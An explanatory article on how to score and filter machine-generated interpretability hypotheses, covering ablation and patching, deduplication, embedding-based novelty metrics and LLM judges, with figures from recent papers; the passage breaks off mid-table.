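# Scoring the novelty and promise of machine-generated interpretability hypotheses

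## What is being scored and what the score is for

Interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers look inside a model for the parts that carry out some task and try to explain what each part does. People used to write all of these explanations, but language models now write many of them, more than anyone has the computing time or attention to test. Researchers therefore need a way to choose which ones to test. One way is to score every untested explanation and test the highest-scoring ones first.

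The items being scored are interpretability hypotheses, which are claims about what some part of a trained model represents or computes, worded so that an experiment could refute them. "The model understands grammar" is too vague to qualify, but a researcher could test "Without this part, the model will continue 'The keys on the cabinet' with 'is'" by removing the part and checking how the model continues the phrase.

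### Components and interventions

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, whose main parts are attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). At each token, an attention head divides a fixed amount of weight among that token and the ones before it, then copies forward information from those with the most weight. The MLP works on each position separately. Researchers number heads by layer and by place within the layer, counting from zero, so head 2.6 (also written L2.H6) is head 6 of layer 2.

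At each token, a layer outputs a long list of numbers, and a single number rarely has one meaning. A sparse autoencoder, a second network trained for the purpose, rewrites the list as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry is a learned feature that is active on only some texts, and one layer may have thousands of them. A "component" is anything in a model that a researcher can study or alter separately: a head, an MLP, a whole layer or a learned feature.

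In an ablation, the researcher removes a component, usually by setting its output to zero, and sees what the model can no longer do. Activation patching instead replaces the component's output with its output on a different input. For example, a competent model completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) pairs this sentence with a corrupted version in which Mary gives the drink and the answer becomes "John". To patch an attention head, a researcher runs the model on both sentences, then runs the first again with that head's output replaced by its output on the second. If the answer shifts towards "John", the head carries information about who is giving. If the answer doesn't shift, either the head has no influence here or its output held the same information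 both times.

### A label, a role and a mechanism

The most modest hypotheses are labels for learned features. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) introduces InterpAgent, a system that writes and tests such labels, mainly on Google's Gemma-2 models. A language model read the texts that most strongly activated feature L0_F9004 and proposed the label "Knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting". After revision, the best-ranked label was about informal French in technical troubleshooting, which added the language the first label had missed. A feature label predicts which texts will activate the feature, but not whether the model's answers depend on it. An intervention could settle that, but InterpAgent runs one only on request.

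A second kind of hypothesis gives a component a role in a task. For example, head 2.6 of Pythia-160M, a small open model, has been called a "previous-token head" in the John-and-Mary task. The name implies that the head attends to the token just before the current one and copies its information to the current position, where later heads use it to recognise a repeated name. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, trace the name to Tigges and colleagues and doubt that it fits. A role predicts more than a label does, because it implies both an attention pattern and how patching should affect the answer.

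Mechanisms go further by describing how components divide up the work. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports one from an automated research system of the same name. The system gave Pythia-1B, a larger relative of Pythia-160M, prompts in which somebody holds a false belief, such as James believing that the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles when it is in New Jersey. It asked about the person's belief in some prompts and about reality in others. Zeroing head L4.H1 cut accuracy on the belief questions from 0.86 to 0.34. Accuracy on the reality questions fell only from 0.78 to 0.71, and the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. Zeroing three other heads lowered accuracy about reality to 0.21 and raised accuracy about beliefs to 1.00. The hypothesis is that separate heads support the two kinds of answer.

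Each item sets the believed answer against the true one, so guessing would score 0.5. The altered model scored 0.34. It gave the true answer the higher probability on about two thirds of the items, although the prompt asked for the answer James believed, so it was not guessing. The intact Pythia-1B's score varies a little within the paper (a comparison across models gives 0.833), but the drop is about 0.5 either way.

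### Why the pool outgrows the tests

The cycle that produces such hypotheses is older than language models. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, a robot scientist for yeast genetics. Adam represented competing hypotheses in logical form, chose experiments to distinguish between them, ran the experiments with laboratory robots and revised the probability of each hypothesis. In interpretability, the experiments are code run on the model being studied, and the scientist is an agent, a language model that can call tools and act on the results over many steps.

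Haklay and colleagues' agent starts with a component and initial measurements on ten prompts. In each iteration, it reads the latest results, writes three to five hypotheses that could explain them, and specifies the next experiments, including patching, which its instructions require. It stops when it returns a final hypothesis, after an average of 4.5 iterations and 14.2 tool calls per component. The agent therefore produces roughly fifteen to twenty candidate statements per component, many of them rewordings. The largest set of components in the study had 64 heads.

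Writing a hypothesis takes far less work than testing it properly. Wang and colleagues' system accepted a set of heads as the site of an ability only if ablating the set lowered accuracy on the target task by at least 0.30. The drop also had to exceed the average for 20 random sets of heads by two standard deviations, and the other abilities had to stay nearly intact. Another 20 controls zeroed random parameters, so testing one claim took about forty ablations, each over hundreds of prompts. The system proposed hypotheses much faster than this. To measure how varied its ideas were, the researchers had it write 140 hypotheses in each of four domains, while the paper reports results for four case studies.

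Tests also fail for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) ran an agent called HYVE on 84 small transformers whose inner workings they knew in advance. HYVE observes a component, states a hypothesis and tests it by intervention. If the test refutes the hypothesis, the refuted hypothesis is added to the context for the next attempt. When HYVE used the stronger language models, it usually based its first hypotheses on what it had observed, but it then wrote incomplete test plans and code that crashed, and it left some claims unresolved. Depending on the language model, between 52% and 93% of its code runs finished without an error. These transformers averaged two components each, and there is little reason to expect testing to go more smoothly on large networks.

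### Novelty, promise, truth and fit

Words like "good" or "interesting" tend to conflate four properties of a hypothesis. Novelty is how far it goes beyond published work and its obvious extensions. Promise is the expected value of testing it, given how likely it is to be true, how important it would be if true, and the resources the test would take. Truth is whether the model works as hypothesized. Fit is how well the hypothesis agrees with existing data. The following four cases, the first three of which are invented, show that each property can occur without the other three.

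Someone proposes that head 7.3 of Pythia-1B attends to tokens in prime-numbered positions. No paper has suggested this, so the hypothesis is novel. But the existing attention plots show no such pattern, the hypothesis is false, and there was never a reason to test it.

A hypothesis can be promising without being novel or true. Suppose a published paper suggests, without testing it, that a single attention head in a popular chat model governs its refusals of harmful requests. The idea is no longer novel because it is already in print. The few available measurements are mildly against it, and it will turn out to be false. Testing it is still sensible. If the chance of success is one in twenty and success would save 200 hours of later work, the expected saving is ten hours, and the ablation takes only one.

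When data are thin, a false hypothesis can fit them better than a true one. Induction heads, a well-documented type of attention head, attend to whatever followed an earlier copy of the current token. If a researcher has only ten prompts for one such head, and none contains a repeated word, the head has nothing to match and attends to the first token instead. "Attends to the start of the text" then fits the ten attention plots better than the true description does. The true description is also already known, so testing it again would teach researchers nothing.

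While studying head 9.9 of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, Haklay and colleagues' agent produced a hypothesis that fit the data but was neither novel nor promising. The first plots showed the head attending strongly to the name of the person about to receive something, and the agent wrote five hypotheses compatible with them. One was that the head simply attends to names at certain relative positions. Heads that attend by position are a familiar idea, and the published account of this head, in which it picks out and copies the recipient's name, already contradicts the hypothesis, so testing it further would be a waste. The agent's next experiments swapped the order of the two names and tried verbs other than giving, changes for which the five hypotheses would predict different results.

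Of the four properties, only fit can be measured directly from existing data. Testing whether a hypothesis is true requires running the experiment. Novelty depends on a literature that nobody has read in full, and promise is an expectation, which no single experiment can measure. People who rank hypotheses therefore use proxy scores, numbers that stand in for the novelty or promise they cannot measure directly. They can eventually check a proxy score against the outcome, the verdict on a hypothesis after testing.

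### Three jobs for a score

The simplest use of a score is to choose which hypotheses to test. InterpAgent's discovery stage gathers a broad set of candidate features, then screens them with an LLM judge, a language model prompted to score or compare items. Between 0.2% and 4.0% survive. For this use, only the order near the cut-off matters, so the score doesn't need to distinguish the 150th hypothesis from the 180th if neither will be tested.

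A score can also steer a search. InterpAgent rates every label on seven measures, mostly of fit, and the agent rewrites the label to improve the weakest one. This repeated revision is more likely to exploit flaws in the score than a single round of selection is. The agent keeps revising until the score rises, so if a label can score well without being right, enough revisions are likely to produce one.

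Scores can also be used to compare systems, as Wang and colleagues did when they had a language model score Mechanist's hypotheses against those of two rivals. This comparison relies on each system's average score, where random errors on single hypotheses largely cancel but a shared bias does not. For example, if the scorer favours dense technical wording and one system writes that way, the wording alone raises that system's average.

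The win rates can also mislead. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a revised label outranked the original for 79% of features when Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the labels, and for 83% when Claude 4 Sonnet did. But each original was ranked against up to four revised labels, and if all five were equally good, a revised one would come first 80% of the time by chance. The ranking also used the measures that had guided the revisions. The French example shows that revision can help, but the win rates alone are not enough to conclude that it usually does.

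### Measuring a ranking

Several metrics measure how well a score ranked the hypotheses once the outcomes are known. Pairwise accuracy is how often the score ranked the better hypothesis higher, across pairs in which one proved better than the other. Chance is 50%. Precision among the top k is the share of the k highest-scoring hypotheses that proved worthwhile, and chance is the share of worthwhile hypotheses in the whole pool.

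Rank correlation compares two complete orderings and runs from −1 (exactly reversed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). One version, Kendall's tau, is the number of pairs on which the orderings agree minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the number of pairs. Haklay and colleagues used it to test whether a score for groupings of attention heads ranked them in the same order as their agreement with the published groupings did. For the John-and-Mary task, tau was 0.739 in GPT-2 small (agreement on about 87% of pairs, ignoring ties) and 0.034 in Pythia-160M (about 52%).

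Pairwise accuracy and precision among the top-ranked hypotheses can disagree badly. Suppose a pool holds 200 hypotheses, 20 of them good, and a score ranks 20 bad ones first, then the 20 good ones, then the other 160 bad ones. Every good hypothesis outranks 160 of the 180 bad ones, so pairwise accuracy is 89%. But precision among the top 20 is zero, so someone who could test only those 20 would find no good hypotheses.

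Even a mediocre score helps with the same pool and budget. Testing 20 hypotheses chosen at random finds 2 good ones on average. A filter that passes 60% of the good hypotheses and 20% of the bad lets through 12 good ones and 36 bad ones, and testing 20 of those 48 at random finds 5 good ones on average. Used as a score, with ties broken at random, this filter would have a pairwise accuracy of only 70%.

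| Filter | Hypotheses left | Worthwhile among them | Found in 20 tests, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 20 | 2 |
| Passes 60% of good, 20% of bad | 48 | 12 | 5 |
| Passes 90% of good, 20% of bad | 54 | 18 | 6.7 |
| Passes 60% of good, 10% of bad | 30 | 12 | 8 |

When good hypotheses are rare and tests are few, rejecting more bad hypotheses helps more than passing more good ones. Raising the pass rate for good hypotheses from 60% to 90% adds fewer than two finds, whereas halving the pass rate for bad ones adds three. However, the stricter filter still rejects 8 of the 20 worthwhile hypotheses, and no one will learn which ones without testing some of the rejects.

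## Removing duplicates and results already published

A pool of machine-written hypotheses contains many rewordings of the same claim and some claims that have already been published. Rewordings tend to receive similar scores, so if there is only room for 20 tests and the top-scoring idea appears in ten wordings, it can take up half of them. It therefore makes sense to remove duplicates and known results before scoring, which is easier when every hypothesis has the same form.

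### A standard form

An entry should name the component, the behaviour it affects, the intervention that would test the claim, the predicted effect and its size, and the rival explanation that the test would exclude. "Pythia-1B has a head that understands other people's beliefs" leaves almost all of this open. The experiment that Wang and colleagues ran on head L4.H1 supplies what is missing:

| Field | Entry |
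|---|---|
| Component | Head L4.H1 of Pythia-1B |
| Behaviour | Answering questions about what a named person believes, when the prompt gives that person a false belief |
| Intervention | Set the head's output to zero |
| Predicted effect | Accuracy on belief questions falls by at least 0.30, and accuracy on questions about reality by less than 0.10 |
| Rival excluded | Zeroing any head would do similar damage |

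The 0.30 is Mechanist's threshold for accepting a set of heads. The 0.10 is invented for this example and replaces Mechanist's looser requirement that other abilities stay nearly intact. Ruling out the rival explanation takes two further measurements. Zeroing randomly chosen heads changed little, and zeroing L4.H1 raised the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) on ordinary text only from 7.96 to 8.05.

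Filling in the last field also makes it easier to notice the remaining rival explanations. These prompts mention the city in James's false belief, so L4.H1 might copy any city mentioned earlier, whether or not anyone believes anything about it. Zeroing random heads cannot rule this out, but testing a prompt in which James once visited Los Angeles, with no belief involved, could.

*AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) uses a shorter form outside interpretability. It describes a system that proposes and tests hypotheses about datasets in fields such as biology and economics, looking for results that surprise a language model. Each hypothesis has a context (the conditions under which it holds), variables and a relationship between them. For a claim about model internals, the context would be the model and the prompts, the variables would be the component and the behaviour,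 and the relationship would be the predicted effect. The intervention and the rival need separate fields because the same claim can sound well supported or untested depending on which experiment someone has in mind.

### Merging duplicates

To remove duplicates, AutoDiscovery first turns each hypothesis into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A clustering algorithm then joins the two closest hypotheses, then the next closest pair of hypotheses or groups, until a single tree contains them all. Each join in the tree marks hypotheses that could be merged as duplicates.

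The procedure uses embeddings only to propose mergers between groups of hypotheses. To check a merger, it takes one representative hypothesis from each group and asks GPT-4o several times whether the two are equivalent. If more than 70% of the answers are yes, it merges the groups. Otherwise, it keeps them apart and doesn't consider larger mergers that contain them both.

The prompt for GPT-4o sets a strict standard. The contexts must be identical, the variables must refer to the same concepts even if their names differ, and the relationships must be statistically equivalent however they are worded. Three invented entries show why this second step is needed:

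- Zeroing L4.H1 in Pythia-1B lowers accuracy on questions about a person's belief.
- Pythia-1B relies on L4.H1 to report what somebody else thinks.
- Zeroing L4.H1 in Pythia-1B lowers accuracy on questions about reality.

The top and bottom entries make different claims but share nearly all their words, so their embeddings are likely to be close. The middle entry is a looser version of the top one. A model that compares the variables should merge the top and middle entries and keep the bottom one separate.

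To check the procedure, Agarwal and colleagues drew 120 pairs of hypotheses from five datasets and had up to three annotators judge each pair. The annotators judged 91% of the pairs to be duplicates. Their agreement was 0.75 on Gwet's AC1, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Both hypotheses in every pair came from the same cluster, so the 91% is the share of proposed duplicates that were correct. The check doesn't measure how many duplicates the procedure left in separate clusters. A program that merged only word-for-word copies would score 100% and still leave most of the rewordings in the pool.

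A missed duplicate wastes a test, but a wrong merger can remove a good hypothesis without anyone noticing, and at 91% about one pair in eleven is wrong. Keeping the merged wordings on file under their representative makes a wrong merger reversible.

AutoDiscovery removes duplicates to count distinct discoveries, so it does this once, after spending its whole budget. Someone choosing which interpretability hypotheses to test would need to remove duplicates before testing to avoid redundant tests. The equivalence rule is also too narrow for planning experiments. "Zeroing this head raises accuracy" and "Zeroing this head lowers accuracy" are opposites, so they should not be merged, but a single ablation settles both. The standard form makes it easy to group entries that share a component, a behaviour and an intervention, and to run one experiment for each group.

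### How varied the pool is

A pool without duplicates can still be narrow. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, found that the titles of machine-generated research proposals were only 0.76 times as spread out as the titles of human papers. To measure the spread of hypotheses about model internals, Wang and colleagues embedded each one, averaged the embeddings to find their centre, and took the mean distance from it:

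D = (1/n) Σ ‖hᵢ − c‖

Here n is the number of hypotheses, hᵢ is the embedding of one hypothesis and c is the centre. D was used to test what Mechanist gained from its literature graph, a structured database of interpretability research. Removing the graph lowered D for sets of the same size, and D stopped growing earlier as the system wrote more hypotheses. The graph therefore seems to broaden what the system proposes, at least as measured by embeddings.

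The mean distance from the centre, D, can be misleading. Suppose embeddings are positions on a line. If 70 hypotheses sit at 0 and 70 at 10, the centre is 5 and D is 5. If 140 hypotheses are spaced evenly from 0 to 10, D is about 2.5, so the pool with two ideas scores twice as high as the pool with 140. D also rises when a system adds a few bizarre hypotheses far from the rest, and it stays the same if every entry is duplicated. Counting the clusters left after removing duplicates would catch the first and last of these problems. Neither measure tests whether any hypothesis is new to the field.

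### Distance from the literature

The simplest novelty measures embed the hypothesis and published abstracts, then compute how far the hypothesis is from the closest abstracts. Some use only the nearest abstract, and others average over the nearest five. But papers cluster more tightly in some fields than in others, so a distance that would be unusual in a crowded field can be ordinary in a sparse one.

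Relative neighbour density, which Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Enabling AI Scientists to Recognize Innovation*, corrects for this by comparing an idea with its surroundings. The method finds the idea's P nearest papers. For the idea and for each of those papers, it then computes the mean distance to the Q papers nearest to it:

ND(x) = (1/Q) Σ d(x, xₖ)

The distance d is the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two embeddings. Despite its name, ND is larger where papers are sparser. The novelty score is the percentage of the P neighbours whose ND is no larger than the idea's own:

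score(x) = 100 × (neighbours with ND ≤ ND(x)) / P

The researchers set P to 100 and Q to 50. If an idea's mean distance is 0.30 and 82 of its 100 neighbours have a mean distance of 0.30 or less, it scores 82. In a sparser field, only 40 neighbours might have a mean distance that low, and the idea would score 40.

To test the method, they used about 25 million biomedical papers and 2.6 million preprints as the literature. They reported AUROC, the fraction of pairs of one novel and one non-novel item that the method ranks correctly, so chance is 0.5.

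| Method | Computer science | Medicine | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative neighbour density | 0.820 | 0.765 | 0.795 |
| Mean distance to the five nearest abstracts | 0.856 | 0.699 | 0.362 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with ten retrieved abstracts | 0.813 | 0.616 | 0.597 |

In the mixed set, the novel papers came from medicine and the others from computer science. The plain distance did worse than chance, which implies it usually scored the old computer science papers as more novel than the new medical ones. Ranking an idea against its own neighbours removes most of that problem.

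The labels make these results weaker evidence of novelty detection than they appear. The "novel" items were recent papers from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and *Nature Medicine*, and the others were the most-cited older papers from the same two venues. A highly cited paper has attracted years of follow-up work, so its neighbourhood is almost always crowded. The test shows that the score can separate new papers from famous old ones, but it includes no recent, unoriginal papers, which are mostly what a filter for machine-written hypotheses would have to catch.

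Distance can also be the wrong thing to measure. As an invented example with P set to 4, take the hypothesis that zeroing all the attention heads in layer 4 of Pythia-1B will change how it continues Icelandic knitting patterns. No paper discusses anything similar, so the hypothesis has a mean distance of 0.60, while its four neighbours have mean distances of 0.25, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40. All four are below 0.60, so the score is 100. But anyone in the field would expect the effect, because removing that much of a model changes its output on almost any text.

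The other hypothesis is that zeroing L4.H1 lowers accuracy just as much when the prompt only mentions a city and nobody believes anything about it. Its wording is close to that of the published result, so its mean distance is 0.11. Its neighbours have mean distances of 0.10, 0.12, 0.15 and 0.20. Only one of these four is 0.11 or less, so the score is 25. But if the hypothesis held, it would cast doubt on the published account of a head for beliefs. The new claim differs from the old one by a few words in the behaviour field, and an embedding of the whole text gives those words little weight.

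### Retrieving papers and comparing them

A different approach uses embeddings only to find relevant papers, then has a language model compare them with the idea. *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (Shahid, Radensky and colleagues, 2025) describes such a checker. It collects candidate papers by searching for keywords and likely titles, and by matching the full text of the idea against passages from papers. It keeps the papers whose embeddings are closest to the idea's, and a language model reorders them by how well they match the idea's purpose, mechanism, evaluation and application. In a separate prompt, a model receives the top papers and several examples labelled by experts, then classifies the idea as novel or not novel and gives reasons.

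The checker counts an idea as novel if it differs from every retrieved paper in purpose, mechanism or evaluation, combines them in a new way, or applies them in a new domain. This rule would reject an exact restatement of the L4.H1 result and accept the copying hypothesis. It would also accept the knitting hypothesis, because nobody has applied the ablation to knitting patterns. A definition for interpretability would also need to exclude obvious extensions.

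Shahid and colleagues report that their method's agreement with experts was about 13% higher than that of existing approaches. The test set had only 32 ideas, and every method received the same ten papers for each idea, so the comparison tested only the prompts, not the search. The search may matter more than the prompts. When two of the researchers rated ideas, they sometimes drew on their own knowledge of the field because the top papers were often insufficient. Their agreement was slightly higher in a second round, when they used only the supplied papers and two categories instead of three. Restricting the evidence makes verdicts more consistent, but a paper the search missed then can't count against the idea.

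### Copied ideas that looked new

Earlier studies of machine-generated research mostly asked experts to rate how novel and feasible the ideas were. Gupta and Pruthi instead asked 13 experts to look for existing work that resembled each of 50 generated research documents. For 24% of the documents, the experts found a source whose method had been paraphrased or heavily borrowed, and the source's authors confirmed the match. Including unconfirmed matches, the figure was 36%. With 50 documents, the 95% interval around the 24% runs from about 14% to 37%.

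The difference in instructions matters because an expert who doesn't recognise the source of an idea has no reason to rate it as unoriginal. Renaming an idea makes its source harder to recognise. One document's "resonance graph" was a new name for something already in the source paper. Automated detectors also did poorly on such documents, mainly because their searches failed to find the source.

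These documents were longer than interpretability hypotheses and covered other subjects, so the 24% may not apply here. But there is reason to expect copying in interpretability too, because a language model trained on a description of a published circuit can restate it as a new idea. If 24% of a pool were copies, a random sample of 20 hypotheses would include about five.

Gupta and Pruthi also found copied work among the showcase examples of The AI Scientist, a system for automating machine-learning research that Lu and colleagues released in 2024. The system did check ideas against the literature. According to Shahid and colleagues, a language model wrote search queries for the idea, read the results and continued until it reached a decision or ran out of rounds. The program then looked for the phrase "decision made: novel" or "decision made: not novel", and counted the idea as novel if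 it found neither. An independent evaluation by Beel and colleagues found that the check had labelled micro-batching for stochastic gradient descent as novel, although this way of splitting training examples into small groups is a standard technique.

When good hypotheses are rare, treating undecided cases as novel wastes a lot of effort, because ideas for which the search fails go straight to testing. A third verdict, "undecided", would let a researcher review those cases or send them back for another search.

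### Testing the novelty measures themselves

It is difficult to measure a novelty score's accuracy directly because nobody has reliable novelty ratings for thousands of ideas. In *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, Liu and Zhai (2026) instead score the same paper against two versions of the literature and check whether the score moves in the right direction. For example, the score should rise when they replace the literature with papers from another field. It should fall when they add a copy of the paper to the literature, or when they substitute papers published later, since later work absorbs earlier contributions. A score that fails these tests can't be measuring novelty well, though passing them doesn't prove that a score measures novelty.

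The benchmark covers ten systems and ten research topics in AI, with 100 papers sampled for each topic. Each number below is the share of papers for which the score moved in the right direction, with ties counted as failures. The AI Scientist's check, adapted to give a probability, ran on only three topics.

| Change to the literature | Nearest abstract | Relative neighbour density | AI Scientist check |
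|---|---|---|---|
| Add an exact copy | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| Add a paraphrase | 99% | 97% | 73% |
| Scatter a quarter of the paper's claims among other papers | 66% | 53% | 50% |
| Replace with papers from another field | 100% | 99% | 89% |
| Remove the papers it cites | 59% | 79% | 64% |

The embedding measures, which need little compute, handled copies and paraphrases almost perfectly and beat a language model with a search tool. They did much worse when the overlapping claims were scattered among other papers. That case is closest to interpretability, where the role of one attention head may get a single line in a paper about a whole circuit. The researchers tested eight of the ten systems with literature published after the paper being scored, and none of the eight reliably scored a paper lower against that literature than against the newest earlier work. Another system, RAG-Novelty,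 has a language model rate a paper alongside retrieved neighbours, and it lowered its score for only 28% of papers when the literature included an exact copy. Giving papers to a judge therefore doesn't guarantee that they affect its score.

The planted copies were artificial, so Liu and Zhai also collected 197 real cases from conference reviews in which a reviewer disputed a paper's novelty and named the earlier work. Adding the named work to the literature lowered the nearest-abstract score in only 25% of cases. In the rest, another paper was already closer, so the score didn't change. Relative neighbour density behaved similarly. The named work was typically the eighth-closest paper, and they estimate that a measure using about 20 neighbours would register it in over half the cases. For screening hypotheses, this is a good reason to have a model or a person read the top 20 results instead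 of relying on the distance to the first.

OpenNovelty, which writes an assessment and cites the papers that support it, did best at tracing overlap. On 50 papers in each of two topics, it correctly attributed every exact copy, at least 96% of paraphrases and more than three quarters of the cases with scattered claims. It raised no false alarms on 99 unaltered controls. But it searched pools of only one or two thousand papers, and finding the right paper in the full literature is harder.

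### Searching interpretability research

Interpretability research is hard to search because its findings are spread over preprints, conference papers and research blogs, and academic databases leave out many of the blogs. Terminology also varies between groups. Researchers who studied the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2 small called head 10.7 a "negative name mover" because it lowered the probability of the correct name. Later work on ordinary text called it a "copy suppression" head because it suppresses words that the model would otherwise repeat. Someone who searched for one term could easily miss work that used the other and conclude that the head's behaviour was unexplained.

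Wang and colleagues point out that a keyword search misses studies that use different words, while a search by meaning returns papers on the same topic that reveal little about the mechanism. They built a literature graph for Mechanist to try to address both problems. It contains about 13,000 papers and blog posts, and the posts come mainly from the research pages of the AI companies Anthropic and Goodfire. A language model tagged each document with its subject, setting and method, and recorded its stated findings and limitations. The team then merged labels that meant the same thing and linked documents through their tags and citations.

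To check a hypothesis, the system rewrites it in the field's vocabulary and drafts the abstract of an imaginary paper on the subject. It searches with keywords and with embeddings of both texts, then follows links in the graph to find work that neither search returned. In principle, a link through the component "head 10.7" could connect the two accounts of that head even though their names share no words.

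Three annotators checked 100 records in the graph and found more than 90% of them accurate. This doesn't show how many papers and posts are missing from the graph, which matters just as much for a novelty check. One could measure the gap by rewording a few hundred published findings, including some from lesser-known blogs, and counting how often the search returns the original.

The graph can also show combinations of component, task and method that few people have studied. Some of these will be real research opportunities, and others will be like the knitting patterns, which nobody has studied because the answer is obvious. A separate problem is that the final ranking of search results considers citation impact and recency. That helps a system looking for well-supported ideas to build on, but an old, little-cited post containing exactly the proposed result could rank below a popular paper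 on a related subject.

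## Asking a language model to judge novelty

After a search finds the closest earlier work, someone has to decide whether a hypothesis goes far enough beyond it. When there are hundreds of hypotheses, researchers often give this job to an LLM judge, whose verdicts cost a few cents each. But a small change to the judge's instructions can reverse its verdicts on the same hypotheses.

### Setting up a judge

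A pointwise judge scores one hypothesis at a time, or labels it novel or not novel. A pairwise judge picks the more novel of two hypotheses. Pointwise judging takes little compute, but it only works if the judge applies the same standard every time. Pairwise judging doesn't need a fixed standard, but because its verdicts are relative, it picks a winner even when neither hypothesis is novel.

The judge's standard for novelty comes from the prompt, which can include a definition, a warning not to credit routine combinations of known methods, or just the question of which idea is novel.

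Language models can also favour an idea because of its position in the prompt, so careful users run each pair of ideas in both orders. The same prompt can produce different answers on different calls, so they also make several calls and take a majority vote. If the votes split evenly, whoever reports the results has to drop the tie, count it as half right or count it as a failure. Users must also decide whether to give the judge related papers (retrieval) and how much it should reason before answering, which many models let them set through an option called reasoning effort.

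The number of calls needed for pairwise judging grows quickly with the size of the pool. Judging 200 hypotheses pointwise, with three calls each, takes 600 calls. The same pool contains 19,900 pairs, and judging every pair three times in each order would take 119,400 calls.

### Tournaments and Elo ratings

A tournament produces a ranking from a small share of the possible pairs. Google's AI co-scientist, a group of language-model agents that propose and refine scientific hypotheses, uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) describe the system in *Towards an AI co-scientist*. Every hypothesis starts with a rating of 1200. Before hypotheses A and B meet, their ratings R give the chance that A will win:

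E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

After the match, A's rating changes according to how far the result differed from that expectation:

new R_A = R_A + K(S − E)

S is 1 if A won and 0 if it lost, and K sets the most a rating can change in one match. Suppose K is 32. If two hypotheses rated 1200 meet, the winner rises to 1216 and the loser drops to 1184. If the winner then meets a hypothesis rated 1100, its estimated chance of winning is 66%, so a win would add 11 points and a loss would subtract 21.

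The co-scientist compares its highest-rated hypotheses in simulated debates over several turns, and the others in a single turn. To check the ratings, Gottweis and colleagues used GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with known answers. Higher-rated answers were more often correct, and taking the top-rated answer to each question gave 78.4% accuracy. Laboratory experiments also supported several of the system's biomedical proposals.

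Neither result validates the ratings as a measure of novelty. A correct answer to an exam question need not be new. The laboratory work covered a few proposals that experts had helped to select, and it did not compare high-rated proposals with low-rated ones. Gottweis and colleagues note that the ratings are not based on independent ground truth.

Playing more matches reduces the random error in a rating but does not reduce any bias in the judge. If the judge tends to pick hypotheses that name many components, a long tournament will rank the pool very precisely by how many components each hypothesis names.

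### A controlled test of six judges

Large tests of novelty judges have mostly used papers written by people. Studies of machine-written ideas have been small because they needed expert annotators. For example, *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) compared model verdicts on generated research questions with expert annotations.

In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) tested judges on both kinds of text. They took their labels from the reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. Claude Opus 4.6 extracted the passages in which reviewers affirmed or disputed a paper's originality. An annotator checked 50 of these and agreed with the model on 47. A paper counted as novel if most of its reviewers praised its originality, none disputed it, and the conference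 accepted it with ratings in the top tenth of its research area. Papers that met all the opposite conditions counted as less novel. This left 154 novel papers and 145 less novel ones. The judges saw only the abstracts, with experimental results removed.

For a second test set, the researchers kept the 154 novel papers and replaced the others with 154 ideas written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave Sonnet the name of a research area and asked it for a novel idea.

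They started from a reference setting and changed one choice at a time. The reference prompt told the judge to act as a senior reviewer, defined novelty, and warned against crediting haphazard combinations of existing methods. The judge used high reasoning effort where available and received no related papers. Pointwise verdicts were the majority of three calls, and pairwise verdicts came from three calls in each order.

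The table gives the results in this setting. The pointwise columns show macro-F1. F1 combines the share of a judge's "novel" verdicts that were correct with the share of novel ideas it identified. Macro-F1 averages this score with the equivalent score for "not novel" verdicts. Random guessing would score about 50. The pairwise columns show the percentage of pairs judged correctly, counting ties as failures.

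| Judge | Pointwise, human papers only | Pointwise, with generated ideas | Pairwise, human papers only | Pairwise, with generated ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.7 | 69.1 | 74.0 | 39.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.7 | 78.4 | 79.2 | 63.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.5 | 88.9 | 82.5 | 86.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 75.2 | 75.0 | 83.8 | 63.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.4 | 64.5 | 83.8 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.6 | 70.5 | 83.1 | 77.9 |

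Claude Opus 4.6 did best overall, and a filter that accurate would prevent many wasted tests. But the human papers came from opposite ends of the conference's ratings, which should make them easy to tell apart. Even after duplicates and known results are removed, a pool of interpretability hypotheses will include many that are neither brilliant nor clearly unoriginal, and the study has no figures for such cases.

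Five of the six pairwise judges did worse when the comparison included generated ideas. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 84% on human papers to 63%, so validating it only on human papers would have overstated its accuracy on these comparisons.

### The effect of one sentence

Short pairwise prompts produced the largest change. Sternlicht and colleagues adapted them from a prompt that Si, Yang and Hashimoto had used to rank ideas in a tournament. In one version, they told the judge that reviewers for a top AI conference had judged one idea novel and the other not, and asked it to identify the novel one. In a second, they left out the statement about reviewers and asked only which idea was novel. In a third, they told the judge that the reviewers had judged one idea *more* novel than the other.

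Converted from percentages to counts, GPT-5.4's verdicts on the 154 pairs of a human paper and a generated idea were:

| Prompt | Chose the human paper | Chose the generated idea | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 120 | 26 | 8 |
| Reviewers judged one novel and the other not | 144 | 6 | 4 |
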